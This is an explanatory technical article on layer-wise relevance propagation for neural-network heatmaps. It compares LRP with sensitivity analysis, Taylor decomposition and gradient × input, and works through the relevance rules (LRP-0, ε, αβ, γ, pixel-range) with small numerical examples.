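# Layer-wise relevance propagation: negative evidence, noise and selectivity in heatmaps

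## What a heatmap of a prediction shows, and two older ways to make one

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single predictions of a neural network. It starts from the number that the network computes for a class, such as "cat", and passes that number backwards through the layers until every input, usually a pixel, has a signed share of it. Drawn in colour, the shares form a heatmap of the image. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They and their collaborators have claimed that LRP shows evidence against a prediction as well as for it, produces less noisy heatmaps than older methods, and is better at picking out the inputs that drive the output. These claims compare LRP chiefly with two techniques already in use at the time, sensitivity analysis and Taylor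 decomposition.

### The class score and its heatmap

A neural network consists of neurons in successive layers. Each neuron i holds a number, its activation aᵢ, and each connection from i to a neuron j in the next layer has a weight wᵢⱼ. The product zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of i to j. Neuron j sums the contributions that reach it, adds a constant bⱼ (its bias), and applies a nonlinear function σ:

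aⱼ = σ(Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

In most of the image classifiers relevant here, σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 1 feed a third through weights 3 and −4, and the third has a bias of −1. The contributions are 6 and −4, so the sum with the bias is 1 and the neuron outputs 1. With a bias of −3, the sum would be −1 and the neuron would output 0.

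The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods usually work on the class score before the softmax, because the probability of a class can rise merely because other classes' scores fall. If two classes score 2 and 1, the probability of the higher-scoring class is about 0.73. If the other score falls to 0, that probability rises to about 0.88, although the class's own score is still 2. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using the score in a related problem, finding an image that a network would rate as highly typical of a class. Below, f(x) is the score of one class before the softmax, given the input x.

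A heatmap assigns one number to every pixel of x for this one score. Colour photographs have three values per pixel, so a method must also merge three numbers into one. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) use a handwritten 3 to illustrate what makes a heatmap good. A heatmap that highlights the whole digit locates the right object but doesn't show why the image is a 3 and not an 8 or a 9. They prefer one that marks the horizontal bar and also the gap on the left, where other digits have a stroke.

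### Slope and value

When a network classifies a photograph as a scooter, we can ask which changes to the photograph would raise or lower the score. This is a question about the slope of f at x. We can also ask what in the photograph produced the current score rather than a score of zero, which is a question about the value of f at x.

The answers about slope and value can differ a great deal. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) discusses a photograph of a scooter in which the slope is large on stretches of empty street. This is reasonable for slope, since painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would increase the score. But it is wrong, or at least unhelpful, as an explanation of the score's value, because the street contains nothing scooter-like that could have produced it.

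Explanations of a value also allow an arithmetic check. If the numbers in the heatmap are shares of the score, they should add up to f(x). But this check is weak on its own. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a heatmap passes it by giving the entire score to the first pixel of every image, or by spreading the score evenly over all pixels.

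### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis explains the slope of the score f. It uses the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when input i changes slightly and all other inputs stay fixed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used gradients of class probabilities to explain single predictions of many kinds of classifier, and Simonyan and colleagues later applied the idea to deep image networks. They started from a linear score, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives at the image. One backward pass computes them all. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute values of the derivatives and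 kept the largest across the three colour channels.

Maps of this kind carry information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to enter the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, in which a program must draw a box around the object. They treated the pixels with the highest 5% of map values as a sample of the object and those with the lowest 30% as a sample of the background. A segmentation algorithm then used colour to complete the outline. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained on labels that named objects without locating them, though the colour segmentation contributed to the result.

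A common variant squares the derivatives instead of taking absolute values. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, use it to show what sensitivity analysis decomposes. The scores add up to the squared length of the gradient:

Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = ‖∇f(x)‖²

The right-hand side measures how steep the function is at x. The value f(x) does not appear in it. A network small enough to work through by hand makes the difference concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases:

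h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), f = h₁ + 4h₂

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the score is 3. Small changes to the input leave h₂ at zero, so the partial derivatives of the score are 2 and −1. Squaring them gives sensitivities of 4 and 1, which sum to 5. Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the score to 6, but the sensitivities remain 4 and 1.

Squaring also removes the minus sign of the second derivative, as does any norm over colour channels. Keeping the sign would help only to a limited extent, because it gives the direction in which to change an input to raise the score, not whether the input's current value supports the class. With the input (2, −1), the derivative for x₂ is still −1, but x₂ now adds 1 to the score of 5. Samek and colleagues made the same point in 2015 about colour images, where the gradient at a pixel is a direction in colour space and does not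 show whether the region holds evidence for or against the class.

### Simple Taylor decomposition

To explain a value, one needs something to compare it with. Bach and colleagues proposed the points where the classifier is exactly undecided, that is, where its output is zero, with positive outputs meaning that the object is present and negative ones that it is absent. Such a point r, with f(r) = 0, is a root point. Simple Taylor decomposition expands the whole network around it:

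f(x) = f(r) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r) · (xᵢ − rᵢ) + remainder

The term f(r) is zero because r is a root of f. Each term of the sum belongs to one input and is that input's share of the score. An input gets a large share if it differs from its value at the root and the score is sensitive to it there.

The remainder contains all the higher-order terms, most of which involve several inputs at once. The method leaves it out because there is no obvious way to divide such terms among single pixels. How much this matters depends on the function and on r. Take f = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), where f = 6. With the root (0, 0), both first-order terms are zero and the remainder is 6. With the root (0, 3), the first input is assigned 6 and the second 0. With the root (2, 0), the first is assigned 0 and the second 6. All three points are roots of f, but each gives a different explanation. In a ReLU network, the remainder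 arises because some neurons switch on or off between r and x, so the slopes at r no longer hold at x.

A good root would remove the object and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building among trees, whose root is the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference x − r then contains only the building, so the trees and sky get no relevance. For a real network, the blurred picture isn't provided, so one has to search for the root.

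Bach and colleagues suggested drawing a line from x to another image whose output has the opposite sign. A continuous function must cross zero somewhere on that line, and repeating the search with many images gives a set of roots to choose from or average. Another option is to use the root closest to x, which keeps the approximation error small. Finding it means minimising the distance to x subject to f = 0. This iterative search requires many evaluations of the network and may fail because the problem is generally not convex.

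The closest root is often an adversarial example, an image that looks identical to the original but gets a completely different output. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, attribute this partly to the number of inputs. Their standard image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so tiny effects add up. If the slope at each pixel is 0.02 in size, shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction lowers the score by about 10, with no visible change to the picture. The difference x − r is then a faint pattern over the whole image and contains no object. A root much further away avoids this but may be unlike anything in the network's training data, or so unlike x that the comparison means little.

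For a smooth function with a positive score, a nearest-root heatmap also cannot show negative evidence, meaning evidence against a class. The gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as x − r, so every product in the sum is zero or positive, whatever the image contains.

Montavon and colleagues tried the nearest-root method on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. The network took pairs of handwritten digits as input and had to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. They had to relax the definition of a root and accept the nearest point where the output was below a tenth of its original value. The heatmaps picked out the right digit but left parts of it unmarked, and their values added up to much less than the score. Sensitivity analysis also put most of its weight on the right digit, though unevenly, and put a considerable amount on the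 empty border of the image. Montavon and colleagues had also developed LRP, as had most early critics of the older methods.

### Gradient × input

One class of networks has a root that needs no search. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the output by the same number, so f(tx) = t·f(x). Shrinking the image towards zero therefore shrinks the score towards zero. All the way down, the same neurons stay on and the gradient stays the same. If r = εx, with ε close to zero, then f(r) disappears, the remainder is exactly zero, and xᵢ − rᵢ becomes xᵢ. The share of each input is

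xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

which is gradient × input. For the small network above with input (2, 1), the shares are 2 · 2 = 4 and 1 · (−1) = −1. They add up to the score of 3, and the minus sign now has a meaning: x₂ held the score down by 1. Most practical networks do have biases, and there the sum misses f(x) by whatever the biases supply.

In their 2016 paper, Samek and colleagues used a linear classifier to compare this kind of decomposition with sensitivity analysis. The table below adds numbers to their example. The score is 3x₁ + 5x₂ − 2x₃, and the input is (2, 0, 1), so the second feature, which has the largest weight, is absent.

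| Feature | Value | Weight | Squared sensitivity | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Sum | | | 38 | 4 |

The score is 4. Sensitivity analysis ranks the absent feature first, because introducing it would change the score the most. Gradient × input assigns the absent feature zero, which matches the intuition that a feature should count only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. Gradient × input also distinguishes the third feature, which lowers the score, from the first, which raises it.

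The intuition depends on zero meaning "absent". Suppose someone recodes the second feature so that its absence is −1 and its presence 0, and adds 5 to the bias to compensate. The classifier makes the same predictions, but gradient × input now assigns −5 to the absent feature. Pixels often raise this problem. If the background of a handwritten digit has the value 0, gradient × input must give every background pixel zero, so the heatmap cannot show the telling gap on the left of the 3. It can show the gap if the background has the value −0.5, as in the experiment with pairs of digits. Zero is also a convention for the output, since adding the same constant to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they ask researchers to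 report the reference point along with the heatmap.

Biases cause other failures. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) write that gradient × input is often preferable to the gradient alone because it uses the sign and strength of the input, but they identify two situations in which it fails. The first is saturation. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. The second is a threshold. At x = 5.01, the function max(0, x − 5) outputs 0.01, but gradient × input is 5.01. Just below x = 5, both the output and gradient × input are zero.

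Montavon and colleagues applied gradient × input, which is simple Taylor decomposition with a root point near zero, to a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The heatmaps covered the digits more completely than those of sensitivity analysis, but 38% of the total was negative. They consider this far more than the share of pixels that really count against the digit, and they attribute it to the root point, an almost blank image that they say is too unlike a digit to serve as a comparison. This diagnosis is plausible, but it is a judgement by eye, since MNIST has no labels for pixels that oppose a class.

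### Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and the arrival of LRP

Two more methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, appear regularly in experiments with LRP. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced deconvolution for networks with max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small region. Deconvolution sends a signal from a chosen neuron back towards the pixels, applying the network's filters in transposed form and setting negative signals to zero. At each pooling step, it returns the signal to the place where the maximum had been. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing a gradient except at the ReLUs. The gradient computation sets the backward signal to zero where the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, whereas deconvolution does so where the backward signal itself is negative.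 Guided backpropagation, proposed in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), does so in both cases. If the backward signals at three neurons are 2, −1 and 3, and the forward inputs were 1, 2 and −1, the gradient computation passes on 2, −1 and 0, deconvolution passes on 2, 0 and 3, and guided backpropagation passes on 2, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation produces very sharp pictures, but both methods discard negative signals, and the numbers that reach the pixels have no known relation to the score. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that both methods largely reconstruct the input image, regardless of which class is being explained.

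Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015 as a way to explain the value of a prediction without these drawbacks. They objected that the derivative at x, used in sensitivity analysis, has no direct relation to f(x), and that Taylor decomposition needs a second point, which is hard to find. LRP needs only x and the activations that x produces. It divides the score among the neurons one layer at a time, keeping the signs, and is meant to produce pixel values that add up to the score. How much LRP differs from earlier methods depends on the rule used to divide the score. *Not Just a Black Box*, published by Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues in 2016, showed that the basic rule reduces to gradient × input for piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLUs.

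## How layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes a prediction

LRP makes two passes through the network. In the first, the ordinary forward pass, the network classifies the input and the program stores every activation. The second pass runs from the output back to the input and assigns a relevance to every neuron. The output neuron of the chosen class starts with relevance f(x), and all other output neurons start with zero.

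*Tutorial: Implementing Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, 2016) uses a photograph of a castle and VGG-16, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The score for "castle" is 11.03, which the backward pass divides among the pixels. The score for "church" on the same photograph is 9.52, and starting the backward pass from this score instead would give a heatmap for "church".

### Messages and conservation

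Suppose that neuron j already has a relevance Rⱼ. LRP splits it into portions, one for each neuron i that feeds j. Bach and colleagues call such a portion a message and write it Rᵢ←ⱼ. Most neurons feed several others, so they receive several messages, and the relevance of a neuron is the sum of the messages it receives. Two equations describe this:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ (neuron j hands on exactly what it has)

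Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ (neuron i adds up what it receives)

Conservation follows from them in two lines:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Σⱼ Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

so neighbouring layers have the same total, and by repetition the pixels have the same total as the output, f(x).

The equations don't determine the size of each message. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than as one algorithm, and many rules satisfy them, including some poor ones. For example, suppose a linear classifier without a bias has two inputs that contribute 6 and −1, for a score of 5. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute contributions gives the inputs about 4.29 and 0.71. These add up to 5, but the second input appears to support the class even though it lowered the score. Using the contributions themselves, 6 and −1, also satisfies conservation and keeps the signs. To narrow the choice, Bach and colleagues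 suggest that when a neuron has positive relevance and a positive sum, an input with a larger positive contribution should not receive a smaller message. Their own rules for neural networks satisfy this condition.

They also warn that working one layer at a time may leave some relevance in neurons that have no sensible way to pass it on, because the split at an upper layer takes no account of the layers below.

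### LRP-0

The simplest rule shares relevance in proportion to the contributions zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ:

**LRP-0:** Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

A neuron gets a large message if it was strongly active and has a large weight to j. If its contribution has the opposite sign to the total zⱼ, the message has the opposite sign to Rⱼ.

A network with two inputs is enough to follow every message. It resembles the one in the previous section, but here both hidden neurons are active:

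h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 3x₂), f = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input (2, 1), the contributions to h₁ are 4 and −1, so h₁ = 3. The contributions to h₂ are −2 and 3, so h₂ = 1. The contributions to the output are 6 and −1, so the score is 5.

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. The message to h₁ is (6/5) · 5 = 6, and the message to h₂ is (−1/5) · 5 = −1. Next, h₁ passes (4/3) · 6 = 8 to x₁ and (−1/3) · 6 = −2 to x₂, while h₂ passes (−2/1) · (−1) = 2 to x₁ and (3/1) · (−1) = −3 to x₂. The messages sum to a relevance of 10 for x₁ and −5 for x₂, for a total of 5. The message of 2 from h₂ to x₁ is positive because x₁ lowers h₂ and h₂ lowers the score, so the two minus signs cancel.

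One can also read the four messages to the inputs as the values of the four paths through the network. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) makes such paths the basic unit and scales their values to sum to one, so here they become 1.6, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.6. These behave like probabilities, except that some are negative or larger than one. A neuron's relevance, in any layer, is then the sum of the values of all paths through it. For h₁ this is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, which is its relevance of 6 divided by the score of 5. Because every layer has the same total, values from different layers are comparable.

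The small network has no biases. When a neuron has a bias, its messages no longer add up to Rⱼ. For example, a neuron with contributions 6 and −4 and a bias of −1 has an activation of 1. If its relevance is also 1, LRP-0 sends out 6 and −4, which add up to 2. The remaining −1 is the bias's share. In general, the messages add up to Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), so a bias can absorb relevance or add it.

There are three ways to handle the bias. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues treat it as an additional neuron with activation 1, which keeps its share, so the pixel relevances add up to the score only approximately. Bach and colleagues mention spreading the bias's share over the inputs. The third way is to leave the bias out of the denominator, as Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) do in the formulas of *Towards Best Practice in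 Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. In the example, the denominator becomes 2, and the messages are 3 and −2. This restores exact conservation but attributes to the inputs an effect that came from the bias.

Small denominators are a more serious problem, because the shares grow without limit as zⱼ approaches zero. If a neuron's contributions are 6 and −5.9, they add up to 0.1, and the shares are 60 and −59, so a relevance of 1 turns into two large messages that nearly cancel.

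### LRP-ε

The second rule adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the sign of zⱼ so that the denominator always moves away from zero:

**LRP-ε:** Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Compared with LRP-0, this rule multiplies every message from j by |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε). With ε = 0.1, the neuron with contributions 6 and −5.9 has shares of 30 and −29.5, half as large as before. Messages from a neuron with zⱼ = 10 shrink by about 1%. The rule therefore weakens messages from neurons whose contributions are small or nearly cancel, and leaves the others almost unchanged.

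LRP-ε does not conserve total relevance, because the relevance lost at each step is not redistributed elsewhere. In the small network with ε = 1, the output passes 5 to h₁ and −0.83 to h₂, a total of 0.83 less than the output's own relevance. The next step loses another 0.83, leaving the inputs with 5.83 and −2.50. These sum to 3.33, so a third of the score is lost. If ε is very large, almost no relevance reaches the inputs.

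Whether a given ε is large depends on the size of the sums in the layer. Montavon's code therefore sets ε to a fraction of the typical size (root mean square) of a layer's denominators. The fraction is 0.1 for a small digit classifier and 0.25 for part of VGG-16. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a fixed ε of 0.1 in every layer of a ReLU network for the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables. This value was large enough to smooth the result, although the scores still resembled those of gradient × input.

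The constant ε also changes the balance of positive and negative relevance. Bach and colleagues compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 on a deep image classifier. The heatmaps for the smaller value showed finer detail and more negative relevance. They argue that neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, such as the one with 6 and −5.9, generate a large part of all negative messages, and that these are the neurons ε weakens. They call this a qualitative argument and checked it on a few images.

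### LRP-αβ

Another way to avoid small denominators is to keep positive and negative contributions apart, so that they cannot cancel. Write z⁺ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁻ for a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. The rule is:

**LRP-αβ:** Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Each of the two fractions lies between 0 and 1 and sums to 1 over the inputs of j. The inputs with positive contributions therefore receive αRⱼ in total and those with negative contributions receive −βRⱼ, which together add up to Rⱼ.

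LRP-α1β0 ignores negative contributions. In the small network, it assigns all of the output's relevance of 5 to h₁, then all of h₁'s relevance to x₁, so the input relevances are 5 and 0.

With LRP-α2β1, the output sends 2 · 5 = 10 to h₁ and −1 · 5 = −5 to h₂. From h₁, x₁ gets 2 · 10 = 20 and x₂ gets −1 · 10 = −10. At h₂, x₂ has the positive contribution, so it gets 2 · (−5) = −10 and x₁ gets −1 · (−5) = 5. The totals are 25 for x₁ and −20 for x₂, which again add up to 5.

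These numbers are large because the rule fixes the ratio of negative to positive relevance in advance. h₂'s contribution to the output is a sixth the size of h₁'s, but its relevance is half the size. h₂ would still get −5 if its contribution were −0.01. In this network, the absolute relevances add up to 5 at the output, 15 in the hidden layer and 45 at the inputs. In larger networks, messages of opposite sign partly cancel when they meet at a neuron, which slows this growth.

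This rule appears in three notations. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before the second term and require α + β = 1. Their usual setting is α = 2 and β = −1, which is now called LRP-α2β1. Kohlbrenner and colleagues still used this form in 2019. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, omit α and write the weights as 1 + β and −β. Montavon and colleagues' 2017 paper uses α − β = 1, as do most later publications. A β of −1 in one paper and a β of 1 in another can therefore mean the same setting.

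The older form also allows values that the newer one excludes by requiring β ≥ 0. Bach and colleagues, for example, use α = β = 1/2 to illustrate conservation. For contributions of 6 and −1 and a relevance of 5, this would give each input 2.5, so an input that lowered the score would count as support.

The proof that the shares add up to one holds only if the neuron has both positive and negative contributions. If all are positive, the second fraction is 0/0. To prevent a crash, many programs add a tiny number to the denominator, which makes the fraction zero, but the shares then add up to α. With LRP-α2β1, a neuron with contributions 4 and 2 and a relevance of 6 would send out 8 and 4, twice its relevance in total. Using α = 1 and β = 0 for such a neuron corrects this and gives messages of 4 and 2. Average pooling, which replaces a small region by its mean, always needs this correction after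 a ReLU layer because all its weights are positive. With α = 2, five uncorrected pooling layers would multiply the total relevance by 32. A neuron can also have only negative contributions and still be active because of a positive bias. Bach and colleagues count a positive bias as part of the positive sum, so in this case the bias receives the positive share.

**Negative outputs.** Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that LRP-αβ assumes positive activations, but class scores can be negative. If two inputs contribute 1 and −6 to a class, its score is −5. LRP-0 returns those contributions unchanged. LRP-α1β0 assigns the full −5 to the input that contributed 1, so the supporting input gets negative relevance. LRP-α2β1 assigns −10 to the supporting input and 5 to the opposing one. A wrong sign at the output then carries over to every layer below.

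### LRP-γ

According to Samek and colleagues, LRP-γ comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It increases positive contributions by a factor of 1 + γ before sharing out the relevance:

**LRP-γ:** Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ, with γ ≥ 0

If the bias is included, it is added to the denominator, and a positive bias gets the same increase. Without a bias, the shares add up to one, and a neuron that has only positive contributions needs no special treatment. The rule is LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches LRP-α1β0 as γ grows without limit.

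Unlike LRP-α2β1, LRP-γ gives a weak negative contribution only a small share of the relevance. In the small network with γ = 1, the contributions to the output become 12 and −1, which sum to 11. h₁ receives a relevance of 60/11 ≈ 5.45 and h₂ receives −5/11 ≈ −0.45. After the second step, x₁ has a relevance of about 6.46 and x₂ about −1.46.

The extra weight also usually keeps the denominator away from zero. For the neuron with contributions 6 and −5.9, γ = 1 gives a denominator of 6.1 and shares of about 1.97 and −0.97, compared with 60 and −59 under LRP-0. But Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, note that a small γ can still leave a denominator close to zero. This can happen when negative contributions outweigh positive ones. For example, contributions of 3 and −6 with γ = 1 give a denominator of 6 − 6 =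 0. An active ReLU neuron without a bias avoids this problem because its contributions have a positive sum, but the problem can occur for a negative class score or a neuron that is active only because of a bias omitted from the denominator.

### The same network under five settings

| Message | LRP-0 | LRP-ε (ε = 1) | LRP-α1β0 | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-γ (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output to h₁ | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.45 |
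| Output to h₂ | −1 | −0.83 | 0 | −5 | −0.45 |
| h₁ to x₁ | 8 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 6.23 |
| h₁ to x₂ | −2 | −1.25 | 0 | −10 | −0.78 |
| h₂ to x₁ | 2 | 0.83 | 0 | 5 | 0.23 |
| h₂ to x₂ | −3 | −1.25 | 0 | −10 | −0.68 |
| **Relevance of x₁** | **10** | **5.83** | **5** | **25** | **6.46** |
| **Relevance of x₂** | **−5** | **−2.50** | **0** | **−20** | **−1.46** |
| Sum | 5 | 3.33 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every column uses the same network, input and score. All five settings make x₁ the main support for the output, but the relevance of x₂ ranges from 0 to −20. Setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 5 to 8, so the presence of x₂ lowers the score by 3 points, a number that appears in no column. Four of the five columns satisfy conservation exactly, so conservation cannot be used to decide which is best. A report that LRP did or did not find evidence against a class is therefore incomplete unless it names the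 rule.

### Pooling and other special layers

The rules above apply to layers that compute weighted sums, including convolutional layers, where each neuron takes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, so the ReLU needs no rule. Batch normalisation rescales activations with statistics collected in training. Users of LRP usually merge it into the neighbouring layer before propagating relevance, which doesn't change the network's predictions.

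For max pooling, Samek and colleagues describe a winner-take-all scheme that sends all relevance to the neuron with the largest activation in the region. Montavon and colleagues instead divide the relevance in proportion to the activations. If the activations in a region are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the pooled neuron has a relevance of 8, winner-take-all gives 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the proportional rule gives 4, 3, 1 and 0. When the two largest activations are almost equal, a tiny change in the input can move all the relevance from one neuron to the other under winner-take-all, while the proportional shares change gradually. Montavon's tutorial replaces max pooling with average pooling in the backward pass, which has a similar effect.

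Some older image networks contain local renormalisation layers, which divide each activation by a term that grows with the activations of its neighbours. The output is not a weighted sum, so Binder and colleagues approximated it in 2016 with a first-order Taylor expansion. The neuron being normalised keeps the sign of its relevance. Its neighbours, which suppress it, can receive relevance of the opposite sign, in proportion to the square of their activations. A simpler alternative ignores the division and passes all relevance straight through.

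Products of two neurons also need their own rule. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process sequences such as text, multiply a signal by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. Suppose the gate is 0.5, the signal is 2 and their product has a relevance of 1. One rule gives all the relevance to the signal, a second divides it in proportion to the two values (0.8 for the signal and 0.2 for the gate), and a third gives half to each. All three conserve relevance, but Samek and colleagues report that the first was clearly better in tests on standard LSTM networks. The gate still has an influence under this rule because it affects how much relevance the product receives. Attention layers in transformers also contain products and have their own rules.

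### The input layer

In the hidden layers of a ReLU network, activations are never negative. Pixel values can be, and zero need not mean "absent" for them. The pixel-range rule, also called the zᴮ-rule, takes this into account. It uses the lowest and highest values, lᵢ and hᵢ, that pixel i can have:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a weight. For a positive weight, the numerator is (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ, so the rule compares the pixel with the darkest possible value. For a negative weight it is (xᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢⱼ, a comparison with the brightest possible value. Neither can be negative, so this layer creates no new minus signs and only passes on those from above.

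For example, a neuron might take two pixels as input, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first is black with a weight of −2, and the second is white with a weight of 3. LRP-0 assigns the black pixel no relevance, because its contribution is 0 · (−2) = 0. Under the pixel-range rule, the numerators are 2 and 3, so the black pixel gets two fifths of the relevance. This is reasonable, since a white pixel in its place would have inhibited the neuron. The rule can therefore assign relevance to the informative gaps beside a handwritten 3, as in the heatmaps of Montavon's tutorial.

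For colour images, the program computes the limits for each colour channel after the usual rescaling of the input. It then adds the three channels' relevances to get one signed number per pixel.

Two other rules for the first layer ignore the pixel values. The w²-rule shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights and suits inputs without fixed limits. The flat rule gives every input of a neuron the same share, even an input with a weight of zero, and this makes the heatmap coarser. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that under certain rules LRP can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the function.

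### Different rules at different depths

Conservation holds neuron by neuron, so each layer can have its own rule. The first applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe how practice had changed by 2019. For an image classifier, the procedure they describe is:

1. In the fully connected layers near the output, use LRP-0 or LRP-ε with a small ε.
2. In the convolutional layers below, use LRP-αβ with α = 1 or α = 2.
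3. At the input, use the flat rule or the pixel-range rule. Applying the flat rule to several of the lowest layers gives a coarser map.

Montavon's code for VGG-16 uses a variant of this that includes LRP-γ. It applies LRP-0 to the three fully connected layers at the top, LRP-ε to the upper six convolutional layers, LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 to the next six, and the pixel-range rule to the first layer. Sarpong and Commey assign LRP-γ to the upper layers of a network, but Samek and colleagues recommend it for the lower layers, as does the tutorial.

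Samek and colleagues explain the order of the rules by what the layers compute. Near the output, the remaining function is simple, and LRP-0 follows it closely. Further down, many nonlinear layers lie between a neuron and the score, and LRP-0 becomes noisy. LRP-ε removes the relevance of neurons with weak or contradictory inputs. In the lower convolutional layers, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt the score, so a rule that favours positive contributions is more practical because it treats neighbouring pixels more as a group. LRP-αβ is less suitable near the output, where Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that it hardly distinguishes between classes.

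This recipe is for image classifiers. LRP-ε has worked well on a convolutional network for text. For a model that answers questions about images, using LRP-α1β0 throughout the image part worked better than a mixture of rules. Samek and colleagues suggest trying LRP-α1β0 in all hidden layers first on an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to tune. However, the resulting heatmap cannot contain negative relevance if the score is positive. Montavon and colleagues gave similar advice in 2017 and recommended switching to LRP-α2β1 if the user needs negative relevance or finds the heatmap too diffuse.

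Researchers can also choose rules by experiment. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares LRP-ε, LRP-γ, LRP-αβ and a rule restricted to positive contributions on the same fixed model and synthetic test graphs, so any differences come from the rule. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses evolutionary optimisation to tune LRP. As Montavon and colleagues noted, selecting rules this way depends entirely on the criterion for a good heatmap. If the criterion is poor, the search will still find rules that score well on it.

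### Implementation and cost

A program does not have to compute messages one by one. Montavon and colleagues break the rule for a layer into four steps, shown here for LRP-0 and the lower layer of the small network:

1. Compute the denominators z with a forward step through the layer: (3, 1).
2. Divide the relevances by them, s = R / z: (6/3, −1/1) = (2, −1).
3. Send s backwards through the weights to get c: 2 · 2 + (−1) · (−1) = 5 for x₁, and (−1) · 2 + 3 · (−1) = −5 for x₂.
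4. Multiply by the activations, R = a · c: (2 · 5, 1 · (−5)) = (10, −5).

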